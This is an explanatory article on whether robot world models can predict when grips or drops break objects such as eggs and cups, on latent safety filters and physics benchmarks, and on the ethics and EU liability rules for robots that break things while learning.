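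Astra can also write its own fast controller. In a pilot on real arms described in *VICTR* (2026), it first wrote a program that sent the arms a new target 30 times a second and enforced safety stops. It then repeatedly looked at the scene and planned one to three seconds of movement for the program to carry out. Physical execution was still the bottleneck, and specialised policies remained better at it. However, this arrangement does let a model apply knowledge from text to movement. A model that has learned from text that an egg survives 5 N could put that limit into its program, which would enforce it much faster than the model itself can respond. The gripper would need a force sensor, and the model would have to recognise that it was holding an egg.

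## What learned world models predict about breakage

An agent that could predict which grips crack an egg would not need to break eggs to find out. Programmers write the damage rules by hand in simulators such as DamageSim, but a learned world model has to infer them from data, most of which shows objects staying intact.

### How world models make predictions

Some world models generate video. Nguyen, Zhang and Bhattad (2026), in *FracGen*, describe a common method. One network compresses a video clip into a much smaller set of numbers, z₁. During training, a program blends these numbers with random noise, z₀:

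z_t = t · z₁ + (1 − t) · z₀

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clip. A second network receives the blend and learns to predict z₁ − z₀, the direction from the noise to the clip. To make a new video, the model starts from noise and takes small steps in the predicted direction, guided by a starting image and an instruction. A decoder then turns the result into frames. For a robot, the instruction can be a planned series of arm positions, so the video shows what the cameras would see if the arm moved that way. Genie, a video model from Google DeepMind, instead learns its own set of actions from video. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that these don't correspond directly to physical actions, so "press with 5 N" may not be among them.

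Other world models predict compressed internal states instead of images. Meta's V-JEPA 2 takes in part of a clip and predicts the numbers its encoder would produce for the rest. In Dreamer, a reinforcement learning method, an encoder turns the camera image into a state z, and a transition network predicts the next state from z and the robot's action. An agent can then learn by trial and error in these predicted states without touching anything real.

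A model that works without pixels can leave out distractions such as flickering light, but it may also leave out a crack. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that an encoder can predict its own next state well while discarding everything unstable about the system. If an encoder gave whole and cracked eggs the same numbers, its next state would be easier to predict, because it would no longer depend on whether the egg cracked. Dreamer also learns to reconstruct the camera image from its state, which works against this if the crack is large enough to show.

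A third approach ties the model to a physics engine. Nguyen and colleagues trained a video generator on a simulator that pulls soft objects until they tear. The simulator divides an object into particles and tracks λ, the factor by which the material around each particle has stretched. It then computes the particle's damage d:

new damage = (λ − λ_onset) / (λ_crit − λ_onset), limited to between 0 and 1

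d = the larger of the new damage and the previous d

Suppose tearing begins at 1.2 times the original length and finishes at 1.6 times. Stretching the material to 1.4 times its length gives a damage value of d = 0.5, which halves the stress it can carry. The damage is permanent, so d stays at 0.5 when the material shrinks back. The video generator learns to produce maps of damage, stress, strain and motion alongside the video frames, which encourages it to represent more than the object's appearance.

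FracGen produces a cake that tears after a short pull and a toy that stretches a long way before tearing. But the user supplies λ_onset and λ_crit, along with the material's stiffness and the direction of the pull. The model therefore shows how an object with a known breaking point would tear, but a robot would still have to find that point. It also covers only pulling, not squeezing an egg or dropping a glass.

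### Why breakage is hard to predict

If one contact in 200 breaks something, a model that always predicts "intact" is right 99.5 percent of the time but misses every break. A more useful model might recognise 90 percent of breaks and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless contacts. In 10,000 contacts, it would catch 45 of the 50 breaks and raise about 100 false alarms, so its accuracy would be 99.0 percent, lower than the first model's. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on breaks and on harmless contacts, is 50 percent for the first model and 94.5 percent for the more useful one.

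Even strong world models get much of their score from assuming that nothing changes. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026) tested models on picking the correct future of a video from several candidates. A version of V-JEPA 2.1 was correct in 73.6 percent of 27,000 trials. A control with the same encoder, which used the present as its prediction of the future, was correct in 44.4 percent. For one of the older V-JEPA 2 models, prediction added only about 4 percentage points.

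Breakage is also abrupt. Sutanto and colleagues' eggs fractured 0.21 mm after first contact, which is about a tenth of a pixel in a camera image that is 256 pixels wide and covers half a metre of table. The frames before the crack therefore look almost identical to those of a safe grip.

Breakage remains hard to predict because it depends on properties a camera can't see. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this with a real robot arm and two cooking tasks. In one, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. They trained one world model on ordinary camera images and another on both camera and thermal images, and gave each a controller that could step in when the model predicted overheating. Over 20 trials, the controller for the model trained with thermal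 images always lifted the pan in time, while the other let the wax overheat 85 percent of the time.

This experiment is also a real example of misleading accuracy. A simple classifier that used only the camera images was right 87.0 percent of the time about whether the wax was too hot, but its balanced accuracy was 62.6 percent. Adding thermal images raised the two figures to 97.9 and 98.8 percent.

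In the other task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can show that a spill has happened but not whether one is coming. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also received readings from a touch sensor on the finger made that mistake only once.

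### How planning turns rare errors into common ones

A world model that misjudges very few actions can still lead a robot to break things often, because the planner may favour those actions. Suppose a planner compares 200 ways of moving a glass to a shelf and picks the fastest one that its model predicts is safe. The ten fastest would all crack the glass. The model has a 90 percent chance of classifying each of these as unsafe, independently of the others, and it classifies the other 190 correctly. On average it misjudges only one action in 200, but the planner has about a 65 percent chance of picking an action that cracks the glass.

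On average, this model is wrong about one movement in 200. A robot that picked at random from the movements the model classified as safe would crack the glass about 0.5 percent of the time. But the planner picks a harmful movement whenever the model has missed at least one, because the harmful movements are the fastest. The probability of at least one miss is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. It rises to 88 percent if the planner searches 400 movements, of which the 20 fastest are harmful.

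*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes the same danger in safety systems that rely on a world model. If the model predicts harmless outcomes for unsafe actions, the system intervenes too late. The standard precaution, which Kahn and colleagues' robots used, is to treat an action as risky when several models make different predictions about it. This fails when all the models make the same mistake. Models trained only on intact eggs would probably all predict that a 50 N grip is safe.

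### Recognising when a failure has become unavoidable

A robot can use a world model to reject actions as well as to choose them. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) observe that a failure often becomes certain before it becomes visible. Once a block has begun to topple, for example, the robot may no longer be able to stop it from falling. Their method learns to recognise such states inside the world model.

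First, people label camera images as safe or failed, and a classifier ℓ learns to give failed states a negative number. The method then learns a value V for each state:

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Here z′ is the world model's predicted state after the action. Suppose a tipping block has ℓ = 0.5 because it hasn't fallen, but every available action leads to a fallen block with V = −1. Then V for the tipping block is also −1. An upright block with ℓ = 1 that the robot can leave alone keeps a positive value. When the next state's value drops too close to zero, a safety policy takes over from the robot's usual policy and picks the action with the highest predicted value.

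In one simulated test, the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. Light contact and tilting were allowed. In an unsafe 28-step sequence, the classifier flagged a failure only at the end, when the red blocks had fallen, while the value function flagged it at step 14, as they began to tip. The table gives the results for 50 starting positions. SQRL, an earlier method, estimates the risk of failure and intervenes when it exceeds a chosen threshold.

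| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| With SQRL, higher risk threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| With SQRL, lower risk threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| With Nakamura and colleagues' filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The Dreamer policy had already trained with a penalty for toppling the red blocks, but it still lifted the green block when that knocked over a red one. The stricter version of SQRL mostly stopped the robot from finishing the task, much as the stress penalty stopped Ikemura and colleagues' agent from lifting tofu.

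In a test on real hardware, a robot arm had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A policy that had learned to grab the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials. With the filter, it spilled them in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter barely changed what a competent policy did.

To train the world model, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 random movements, 150 lifts without a spill and 150 with one. They write that the filter "can only protect against outcomes that the world model can predict", so the training data has to include some failures. The filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from M&Ms bags, which are stiffer. The model's image encoder probably encoded the two kinds of bag similarly, but the part that predicts movement had not been trained on how M&Ms bags behave.

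Such a filter has much less time to act when the object is brittle. Nakamura and colleagues' filter ran 15 times a second, and a gripper closing on an egg at one millimetre per second adds about 14 N of force between checks. The filter would therefore have to act by the time the force reached about 31 N to keep an average egg from breaking, and at a lower force for a weak one.

Cao and Bansal try to make these filters more robust to errors in the world model. At each step, their method compares the state the model predicted with the state its encoder infers from the new image. If recent predictions have been poor, it considers a wider range of possible next states and uses the worst safety value among them. They tested this on a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The car hit an obstacle when using other filters, including one based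 on disagreement between models, but their filter responded to the growing prediction error and steered the car away in time.

Prediction errors appeared before the car crashed, but an egg behaves just as a model of unbreakable eggs would predict until the shell breaks. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) instead proposes treating every unfamiliar state as unsafe. This could keep a robot from trying a 50 N grip it had never seen, but it doesn't guarantee zero failures.

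### Tests of physical reasoning

All these uses depend on how well world models predict physical events in general. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,416 short videos from a photorealistic simulator. The videos cover four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, keep their shape and structure, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through one another. They come in groups of four, two possible and two impossible. In one group, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way. The ball can roll straight on only if there is no brick, so a model can't succeed by learning which movements look odd.

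People judged 96.4 percent of the videos correctly, and 92.4 percent of those in a harder set with withheld answers. The models that Bordes and colleagues tested in 2025 scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Later studies have trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal states of such models. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims in Video World Models?*, published in November 2026, reports that a simple probe on a V-JEPA 2 model distinguished possible from impossible events about 58 percent of the time. A probe for appearance on the same model was right about 98 percent of the time.

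In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), V-JEPA 2 scored 41, 57 or 78 percent on IntPhys 2 videos, depending on the probe. The highest score came from a probe that could combine information across time, which suggests that the model holds more physical information than simpler tests can extract. The scores are all multiples of 1/51, which suggests a test set of only 51 cases, and a probe learns from labelled examples, so 78 percent isn't comparable with the human score. These studies also cover research models rather than the newest general-purpose systems.

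One of the principles IntPhys 2 tests is that objects keep their shape, so a model scores well if its surprise, usually measured as prediction error, is high when they don't. A shattering vase would also produce high prediction error, even though the event is physically possible. A robot needs a model that distinguishes a vase changing shape for no reason from one changing shape because it hit the floor.

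*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests whether video models learn physical principles or only produce realistic pixels. It uses real footage of 66 experiments in solid mechanics, fluids, heat, optics and magnetism, each filmed twice from three angles. A model receives the opening of a video, or only the last frame of that opening, and generates the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how strongly things move in the generated video and the real one. The similarity between the two real takes sets the ceiling on the score, because the same experiment never unfolds in exactly the same way twice.

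In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the Physics-IQ test and found unclear descriptions for 69 of its 198 videos and irrelevant movement in 59. They corrected both and changed the scoring so that each video's ceiling depends on how closely a second real take matches the first. If a generated video overlaps with the real movement by 0.3 and the second take overlaps by 0.6, the model gets half marks on that measure. The corrections reordered the six models they tested, and Wan 2.2 fell from first to third.

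In November 2026, *K2V* (2026) had the best score on the corrected test, 55.0 out of 100. FLUX 3 scored 51.1 and Odyssey 3 Pro 50.0, and both reached 54.7 when they generated eight videos and submitted the best-ranked one. In K2V, a separate planner determines what the scene looks like at chosen moments, and the video model only fills in the movement between them. This could suit breakage, where the main question is whether the object ends up broken.

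Attractive video is poor evidence of correct physics. *PVBench* (2026) tested six video models and found that some of those with the best images ranked lower on physical measures. Anyone judging a world model by its looks could therefore overrate one that shows a glass bouncing off a stone floor instead of breaking.

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, examined why such errors occur. They trained video models on a two-dimensional simulator in which simple shapes move and collide according to known laws. Because the simulator could supply unlimited data, they could test whether larger models trained on more examples learned those laws. They tested each model on situations like those in training, on new combinations of familiar elements, and on situations outside the training range.

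Outside that range, the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Kang, Yue and colleagues found that colour mattered most in determining which example was closest, followed by size, speed and shape. They conclude that scaling alone isn't enough for a video model to discover physical laws. A model like this could match the steel ball painted like an egg to real eggs by its colour and predict a crack. These were small models in a very simple world, so the order may not hold for today's video generators.

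### Tests that include breaking

Few tests of world models include breakage. *Miller-Index-Based Latent Crystallographic Fracture Plane Reasoning and generation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompted generative models for videos of shattering glass and dropped objects, and examined whether the cracks and fragments looked plausible. The study was exploratory and assigned no scores. Nguyen and colleagues created a benchmark for tearing, on which FracGen outperformed existing video generators. They say that earlier video models with built-in physics had no mechanism for material failure.

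Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PAN 2*, came closer to the egg problem by having a world model simulate an egg dropped from three heights onto ten surfaces. In PAN 2, a large language model writes a timed description of what will happen, and a video model trained from scratch generates the matching images. The simulated egg broke on hard surfaces, more violently from greater heights, and bounced on pillows and sponges. On cardboard and water, it survived the lower drops and broke after the higher ones. The model also made mistakes, such as showing an egg bouncing off a single layer of bubble wrap as if the wrap were much softer.

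The training videos included breaking eggs but not this range of surfaces, so PAN 2 did more than replay a clip. In most cases, though, the language model determined whether the egg broke, and the video model only showed it. PAN 2's success may therefore come more from what people have written about eggs than from what the video model learned from videos of them. The test also checked only whether results changed in the expected direction, not whether they matched what would happen to a real egg dropped from a particular height.

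On a wider set of tests, PAN 2 answered 76.9 percent of the questions about physical laws as expected, and the six models compared ranged from 46.4 to 78.9 percent. In everyday chores, PAN 2 carried out 75.1 percent of the individual steps but completed only 34.0 percent of the plans in full, which was still the best result. All the plans were designed to succeed. To learn what breaks, an agent also needs to simulate plans that fail, but Chen and colleagues left this to future work because testing it would need more faithful simulation than current models offer.

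### What a simulated world has to retain

An agent can learn from breaking a simulated cup only if the cup stays broken. Chen and colleagues say that for an agent to learn inside a world model, the model must carry the state of the world from one action to the next, hold facts that the agent doesn't know, and keep track of places the agent has left.

Starting each clip from the last frame of the previous one is enough when everything important is visible. PAN 2 folded a paper plane this way, fold by fold. But the last frame can't preserve a crack too fine to see or a broken plate inside a closed cupboard.

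To test hidden facts, Chen and colleagues simulated a ball in a tube with a blue cap and a red cap. They specified in PAN 2's text input that the red cap was glued shut, but didn't tell the agent. The agent pulled and twisted the red cap, wrongly concluded from one clip that it had come off, and tried to shake the ball out. On its sixth attempt it removed the blue cap instead and succeeded. An agent could in principle learn an egg's strength the same way, if the simulated world stored a breaking force and applied it consistently. But although the agent discovered the glue, a person had given the world model that fact, and someone would also have to supply the egg's breaking force.

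In the longest test, an agent cooked pasta in an unfamiliar kitchen over 19 actions and almost five minutes of video. A written memory recorded where objects were and what condition they were in, and objects stayed where the agent had found them. But the kitchen's appearance drifted. A stove with two burners became one with four, the sink changed shape, and pasta appeared in the colander before the agent drained it. The agent finished anyway. If a stove can gain two burners, though, a cracked glass could presumably become whole again, and an agent that saw this would learn that damage doesn't last. Recording "cracked" in the written memory should reduce the risk.

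Chen and colleagues also argue for keeping the world model separate from the agent. When the two train together, the model may drift towards predicting that the agent's plans will succeed, a tendency they call wishful simulation. If this happened with a robot handling eggs, the model would predict that a firm grip is always safe.

### Testing robot policies inside a video model

A world model can help prevent damage without predicting it. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team adapted the company's video model Veo 2 to show what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see as the arms moved. The team then ran robot policies in the generated video and compared the results with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

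The simulator ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most. A new object to handle hurt it most, followed by a new background, and extra objects on the table hurt it least.

The team also used Veo to search for unsafe behaviour. They edited images to add hazards, such as a pair of scissors lying on an open laptop. When told to close the laptop, the simulated robot did so without moving the scissors, which could break the screen. The simulation revealed this mistake without putting a real laptop at risk, and the real robot made the same mistake when the team recreated the scene with props.

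In this test, Veo predicted what the robot would do, and people supplied the knowledge that scissors can crack a screen, so the video didn't have to show a crack. The method is therefore already useful for accidents a person can recognise from the robot's movements. It is much less useful for an egg, because a safe grip and a crushing one look alike. The team also reports that contact with small objects is still difficult to simulate. In one clip, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

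### More video, or touch and failures as well

Some researchers expect larger models and more video to fix most of these problems. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) argues that models can learn basic physics by predicting ordinary footage. V-JEPA, one such model, scored 98.3 percent on the original IntPhys test. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) describes recent video generators as much better than those in the first Physics-IQ study. PAN 2's score on physical laws rose from 75.4 to 79.1 percent when its training moved to sharper and longer clips. The score didn't improve in later training stages, which selected for visual quality and human approval.

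Other results suggest that models can't learn everything about physics from video alone. V-JEPA's score fell to 53.8 percent on IntPhys 2, which has more realistic scenes. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) suggests the same in its title, and *World Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as an open question whether a model can learn how the world works without acting in it. In *Time-JEPA* (2026), the original V-JEPA was right about pairs of possible and impossible videos 50.7 percent of the time. Further training on video raised this to 55.6 percent, and adding physical measurements recorded over time brought a smaller gain, to 57.8 percent.

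Whether a world model can learn to predict breakage from video probably depends on how the object breaks. When an egg falls, video shows most of what matters, including the floor and the height of the drop, which determines the landing speed (about 4.4 metres per second from one metre). With enough footage, a model could learn which falls break eggs, and PAN 2's results suggest that text can supply part of this knowledge too. But no amount of ordinary video can show the tiny movement between a safe grip and a crushing one. To learn when a squeeze will break an egg, the model needs force readings, including some from eggs that cracked.

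Kim and colleagues found that such sensors may be needed only during training. They used thermal images to help train the wax model, then ran it with only an ordinary camera. It still avoided more failures than a model trained on camera images alone, though it was more cautious. A laboratory could therefore fit expensive sensors to a few robots and share the resulting model with many cheaper ones. This works for wax because melting changes its appearance, so the model can learn to link camera images to temperature. An egg looks the same until it cracks, so a robot that has to grip one firmly would still need its own force sensor.

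## When it is acceptable for a machine to break things in order to learn

To get force readings from eggs that cracked, someone has to crack eggs. Whether that kind of damage is acceptable depends a great deal on whose property breaks. In one case, a laboratory crushes a potato chip that it bought for the purpose. In a second, a household robot learning to wash up cracks a customer's cup, which any shop could replace. In a third, the same robot squeezes too hard on an heirloom teapot that the customer's grandmother brought when she emigrated.

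### The case for breaking things

The main argument for destructive exploration is that nobody can measure a breaking point directly without breaking something, and that one break in a laboratory may prevent many in people's homes. Suppose a household robot handles 20 cups a day and breaks one in 10,000, or about one every 500 days. Researchers then crush 500 cups in a laboratory and use the results to halve the risk. If 10,000 homes have these robots, breakages fall from 20 cups a day to 10, so after 50 days the experiment has saved as many cups as it destroyed.

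By contrast, a robot that learns alone and breaks three of its owner's cups to halve the risk of breakage would need about eight years to save three cups. Experiments in a home therefore save cups only if the robot shares what it learns with many others, and then one customer loses the cups while the others benefit.

This reasoning supports crushing the chip, but it gives much less support to breaking the customer's cup, because the laboratory could buy the same cup from a shop. A new cup wouldn't have the same hairline cracks from years of washing, but if the robot broke the customer's cup to measure them, there would be no cup left to handle more carefully. The same is true of the teapot, and the robot could learn about as much about old porcelain from chipped teapots bought at a flea market.

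*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) also traces an older argument for learning from mistakes through political theory. Karl Popper preferred limited social experiments to revolutionary change. Charles Lindblom thought planners know too little to do better than take small steps and correct them. Aaron Wildavsky argued that trying to anticipate and prevent risks often makes people worse at dealing with surprises. A robot trained without any breakage could have a similar problem. If a cup cracked, the robot might keep scrubbing it, or put it back on the shelf for someone to drink from.

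David Collingridge's control dilemma adds a reason to make the mistakes early. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know its effects, and by the time the effects are clear, it may be too entrenched to change. Engineers can more easily change how a robot grips cups when it is in 100 homes than when it is in 100,000. But these writers had limited, correctable mistakes in mind, so their arguments support risking the chip and perhaps a few cups, but not the teapot.

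### The case against

Breaking things wastes them, which is why Ikemura and colleagues didn't repeat their trials with real tofu. Wasting one chip hardly matters, but learning from breakage can take hundreds of objects. Rather than ruling out breakage, this waste seems to be a reason to learn more from each break, as OMRON's researchers did by recording the whole squeeze.

With the customer's cup, ownership matters more than waste. Even if the company pays for the cup afterwards, it has still used the customer's property in an experiment without asking. Consent largely removes this objection, for example when the customer puts out some old mugs for the robot to practise on.

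In Moldovan and Abbeel's terms, a robot that breaks a cup or the heirloom teapot can't return to a state in which that object is whole. If "home" means a cupboard with enough usable cups, though, buying another cup restores it, but no purchase can replace the teapot. The robot also can't identify heirlooms by looking, since a teapot with no resale value may be the object the family values most. If one object in 200 is irreplaceable, a robot that tests ten unfamiliar objects at random has about a 5 percent chance of testing at least one irreplaceable object. That risk is a reason for caution with every object the owner hasn't cleared for testing.

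Danger to bystanders has little to do with an object's value. A crushed chip harms nobody, but a cheap cup can leave shards on the floor or spill hot tea on a child. A robot could wait until the room is empty, but it would have to judge correctly that nobody is there. The Claude models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested as robot controllers often misread their surroundings, so letting such a model decide on its own when to break something would be unwise.

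The last worry is that a machine that learns to break objects may treat living beings the same way. Immanuel Kant made a related argument about people. He thought that destroying beautiful things for no reason weakens a feeling that supports morality, and that cruelty to animals makes a person hard towards other people.

Whether or not breaking things can corrupt a robot's character, its policy can apply the force it learned on one object to another, as Ikemura and colleagues' agent seemed to do when it went from a rigid block to tofu. A policy that has learned to crush objects might grip a hamster with similar force.

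The risk that a machine will carry over a destructive habit from training depends on whether training rewards breakage. Wang and colleagues' gripper crushed eggshells and chips by a fixed procedure and got no reward for breaking them, so it had no such habit to carry over. An agent with a curiosity reward for new effects could learn one, because breaking an object can earn it reward directly. A laboratory that wants to crush chips can easily choose the fixed procedure.

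### Conditions for a responsible experiment

Van de Poel proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. He calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it, which is clearly true of household humanoids. He compares three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule) and adapts their requirements into 16 conditions. The conditions rest on four principles from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He treats each condition as binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, not as an item on a checklist, and accepts that experience may show that some need revision.

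One condition is that researchers first exhaust other reasonable ways to learn about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. Breaking the chip can meet this condition because it is itself a laboratory test, but breaking the customer's cup usually doesn't, because the company could have crushed its own cups instead.

Van de Poel argues that individual informed consent is the wrong test for most new technologies because it can be impossible to identify everyone affected, one person's refusal could block something that benefits many, and nobody can inform people about risks that are still unknown. The problem of refusals arises when risks are shared, as with a nuclear meltdown. It hardly applies to a robot in a kitchen, because one household can refuse the robot without affecting its neighbours. The problem of unknown risks does apply, since the company can't tell the owner which objects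 the robot will break.

In place of individual consent, van de Poel requires that people are informed, that democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment, and that the people affected can influence it and withdraw. People could influence a learning robot's experiments by marking cupboards it must leave alone, and could withdraw by switching off the experiments while the robot keeps washing the dishes. An owner who has to give up the robot to stop the experiments has a much weaker right to withdraw. Guests and children need protection too, because the owner's agreement doesn't cover their safety or belongings.

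*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work. Withdrawing from an experiment is harder there than at home, since a warehouse worker usually can't send the robot away.

The robot's experiments should stay within limits that its learning can't change. The company could cap the grip force, restrict experiments to objects the owner has cleared, and stop them whenever someone enters the room. Someone also has to watch the results. In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, Kroes points out that nobody learns anything from an experiment without close monitoring, and that a real experiment is one people can stop. Van de Poel adds that monitoring must respect privacy, which is difficult here because the evidence of a broken cup may be a video of someone's kitchen.

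*Reversibility.* Van de Poel asks for harm to be reversible, and for compensation only where it isn't. Replacing a broken cup nearly reverses the harm. The loss of the teapot can only be compensated, and money is a poor substitute, so a robot shouldn't experiment on the teapot unless its owner has knowingly agreed.

The *Editors' Overview* of a journal issue on experiments and technology describes Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between epistemic and action-guiding experiments, which is useful for the cases in between. Squeezing a cup until it cracks is an epistemic experiment, because it aims at knowledge. Trying a slightly different grip to see whether it gets the cup into the cupboard is an action-guiding experiment, because success is itself useful to the owner. A home robot can hardly avoid action-guiding experiments, but it does not need to do epistemic ones.

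*Gradual scaling.* A company should move from the laboratory to a few homes and then to more, but a small trial provides only weak evidence about rare accidents. Suppose 100 homes use a robot for 30 days and no heirloom breaks. Those 3,000 days of use are still compatible with a true rate of about one broken heirloom per 1,000 days. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) reports a projection of around 82,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2026. At this rate, that many robots working in homes could break about 82 heirlooms a day. Software updates make it easy to skip the gradual steps, because a company could send a newly learned grip to every robot overnight. To scale gradually, it would have to release each important change to a few homes first, as it would a new product.

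### What the alternatives cost in knowledge

Simulation avoids the most harm because no real object breaks. It is a good place for a robot to make dangerous mistakes, such as knocking a teapot off a shelf while reaching past it. But the robot learns the breaking points the programmers chose, which may not match those of real objects.

Surrogate objects, such as reusable fragile ones, provide real contact and real sensor noise without risking the valuable object. They are more useful the more closely they match it. The laboratory can buy a cup identical to the customer's, which is close to the best possible surrogate. It can use other old teapots to learn how strong porcelain like the heirloom's tends to be, but not whether the heirloom itself has a crack under the glaze.

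Low-force trials usually pose only a small risk to the real object. A robot that lifts a cup with a gentle grip learns how heavy and slippery the cup is. It also learns that this force is safe, but not how much more the cup could take, which it would need to know to grip harder if the cup were soapy and started to slip.

Asking the owner prevents harm only if the robot asks in time and the owner answers correctly, and the robot may still drop the object afterwards. But the owner can tell the robot things that the other methods can't, for example that the teapot belonged to a grandmother or that someone has glued its handle back on. Few owners could say how many newtons of force would break an object. Questions also take up the owner's time, and in the theoretical work on asking for help, the number of questions keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

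These methods work best together. Researchers can crush cups in a laboratory to find a safe range of forces, and a home robot can then start at the bottom of that range and ask about anything unusual. The robot should ask before handling an heirloom teapot and, if in doubt, leave it where it is.

### Who pays for the cup

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, without requiring proof that they were careless. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to cover older ones. The new directive explicitly includes software. A robot maker that builds a free, open-source control policy into its product is also liable if the policy is defective.

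The directive gives people a right to compensation for damage to their property, but not for damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work.

| What broke | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| The laboratory's chip | None, because the laboratory uses it only for work |
| A cup in a café | None, though other law may give the café a claim |
| A cup in a home | The owner's material loss, if a defect in the robot caused it |
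| The heirloom in a home | The material loss, plus sentimental loss only where national law allows it |

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), whether a robot is defective depends on whether it provides the safety that the public at large can rightly expect. Careful people break cups too, so a broken cup doesn't prove that the robot was defective. The directive sets no acceptable number of breakages, but its preamble states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. An owner would therefore probably have a better claim if the robot broke the cup while testing its strength than if it let the cup slip.

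Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise when a robot learns after sale. Companies can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it comes from software they still control. Being able to send updates counts as control. Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. If continuous learning changes a robot so much that the law treats it as a substantially modified product, the ten-year limit on claims restarts from the date of the change.

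The company can't avoid this liability by contract, so an owner who ticks a box accepting breakages can still claim compensation. A warning doesn't make a defective robot legally safe either. The owner's consent therefore matters more in deciding whether the experiment is ethical than in deciding who pays, although a court may reduce the compensation if the owner was partly at fault, for example by approving the teapot for strength tests.

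The owner has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be hard with a neural network, so the directive makes it easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the robot's force readings, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If proof is still too difficult for technical reasons, the owner only needs to show that a defect or the causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

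Few people will go to court over one cup, even with a strong claim, so owners may bear the cost of many small breakages unless companies offer to replace what is broken. In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 also makes producers liable without proof of carelessness, but it excludes property claims of £275 or less. The owner of an ordinary cup would have to rely on contract or negligence law. The new European directive sets no minimum for property claims.

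*Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting on sending out robots as a cleaning service, so the customer never buys the machine. The European directive doesn't cover services as such, but it counts a company that builds a product for its own use as a manufacturer. A similar company in Europe that built its own robots could therefore be liable if a defective one broke a customer's cup.

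### European rules for machines that change their own behaviour

Liability law deals with damage afterwards, while the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery sets requirements that manufacturers must meet beforehand. It applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers must assess the hazards that could foreseeably arise as a machine's behaviour evolves as intended. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and must block any change to its own settings or rules that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. Systems that use self-evolving machine learning to perform a safety function must go through a special assessment.

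These rules resemble van de Poel's conditions on containment and stopping, but they give the teapot little protection. The regulation is meant to protect property "where appropriate", but its safety requirements define a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so a robot that cracked cups without endangering anyone would create no hazard.

The regulation may not apply to the robot. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they fall under the rules for low-voltage or radio equipment, as a robot with Wi-Fi probably would. The exclusion could therefore depend on whether a humanoid that washes dishes counts as a household appliance. The regulation also exempts machines specially built for temporary use in research laboratories, including some of the robots that might crush the chip.

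According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amendment published in July 2026 moves the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the EU's AI Act and into the machinery regulation. The European Commission still has to write these requirements. They will concern health and safety, so they may not protect objects such as cups either.

### Damage by robots already in use

Household humanoids have had little time to build up a record of damage. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that start-ups were only beginning to test them for home use and experts expected wider adoption to take years. Rachman and colleagues put humanoid shipments at about 2,500 in 2024, compared with about five million industrial robots in use, most built for a single repetitive task.

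Small error rates add up. A robot that acts as intended 99 percent of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day. This failure rate is illustrative rather than measured, and most mistakes presumably break nothing, but a household robot would still have many chances to damage something.

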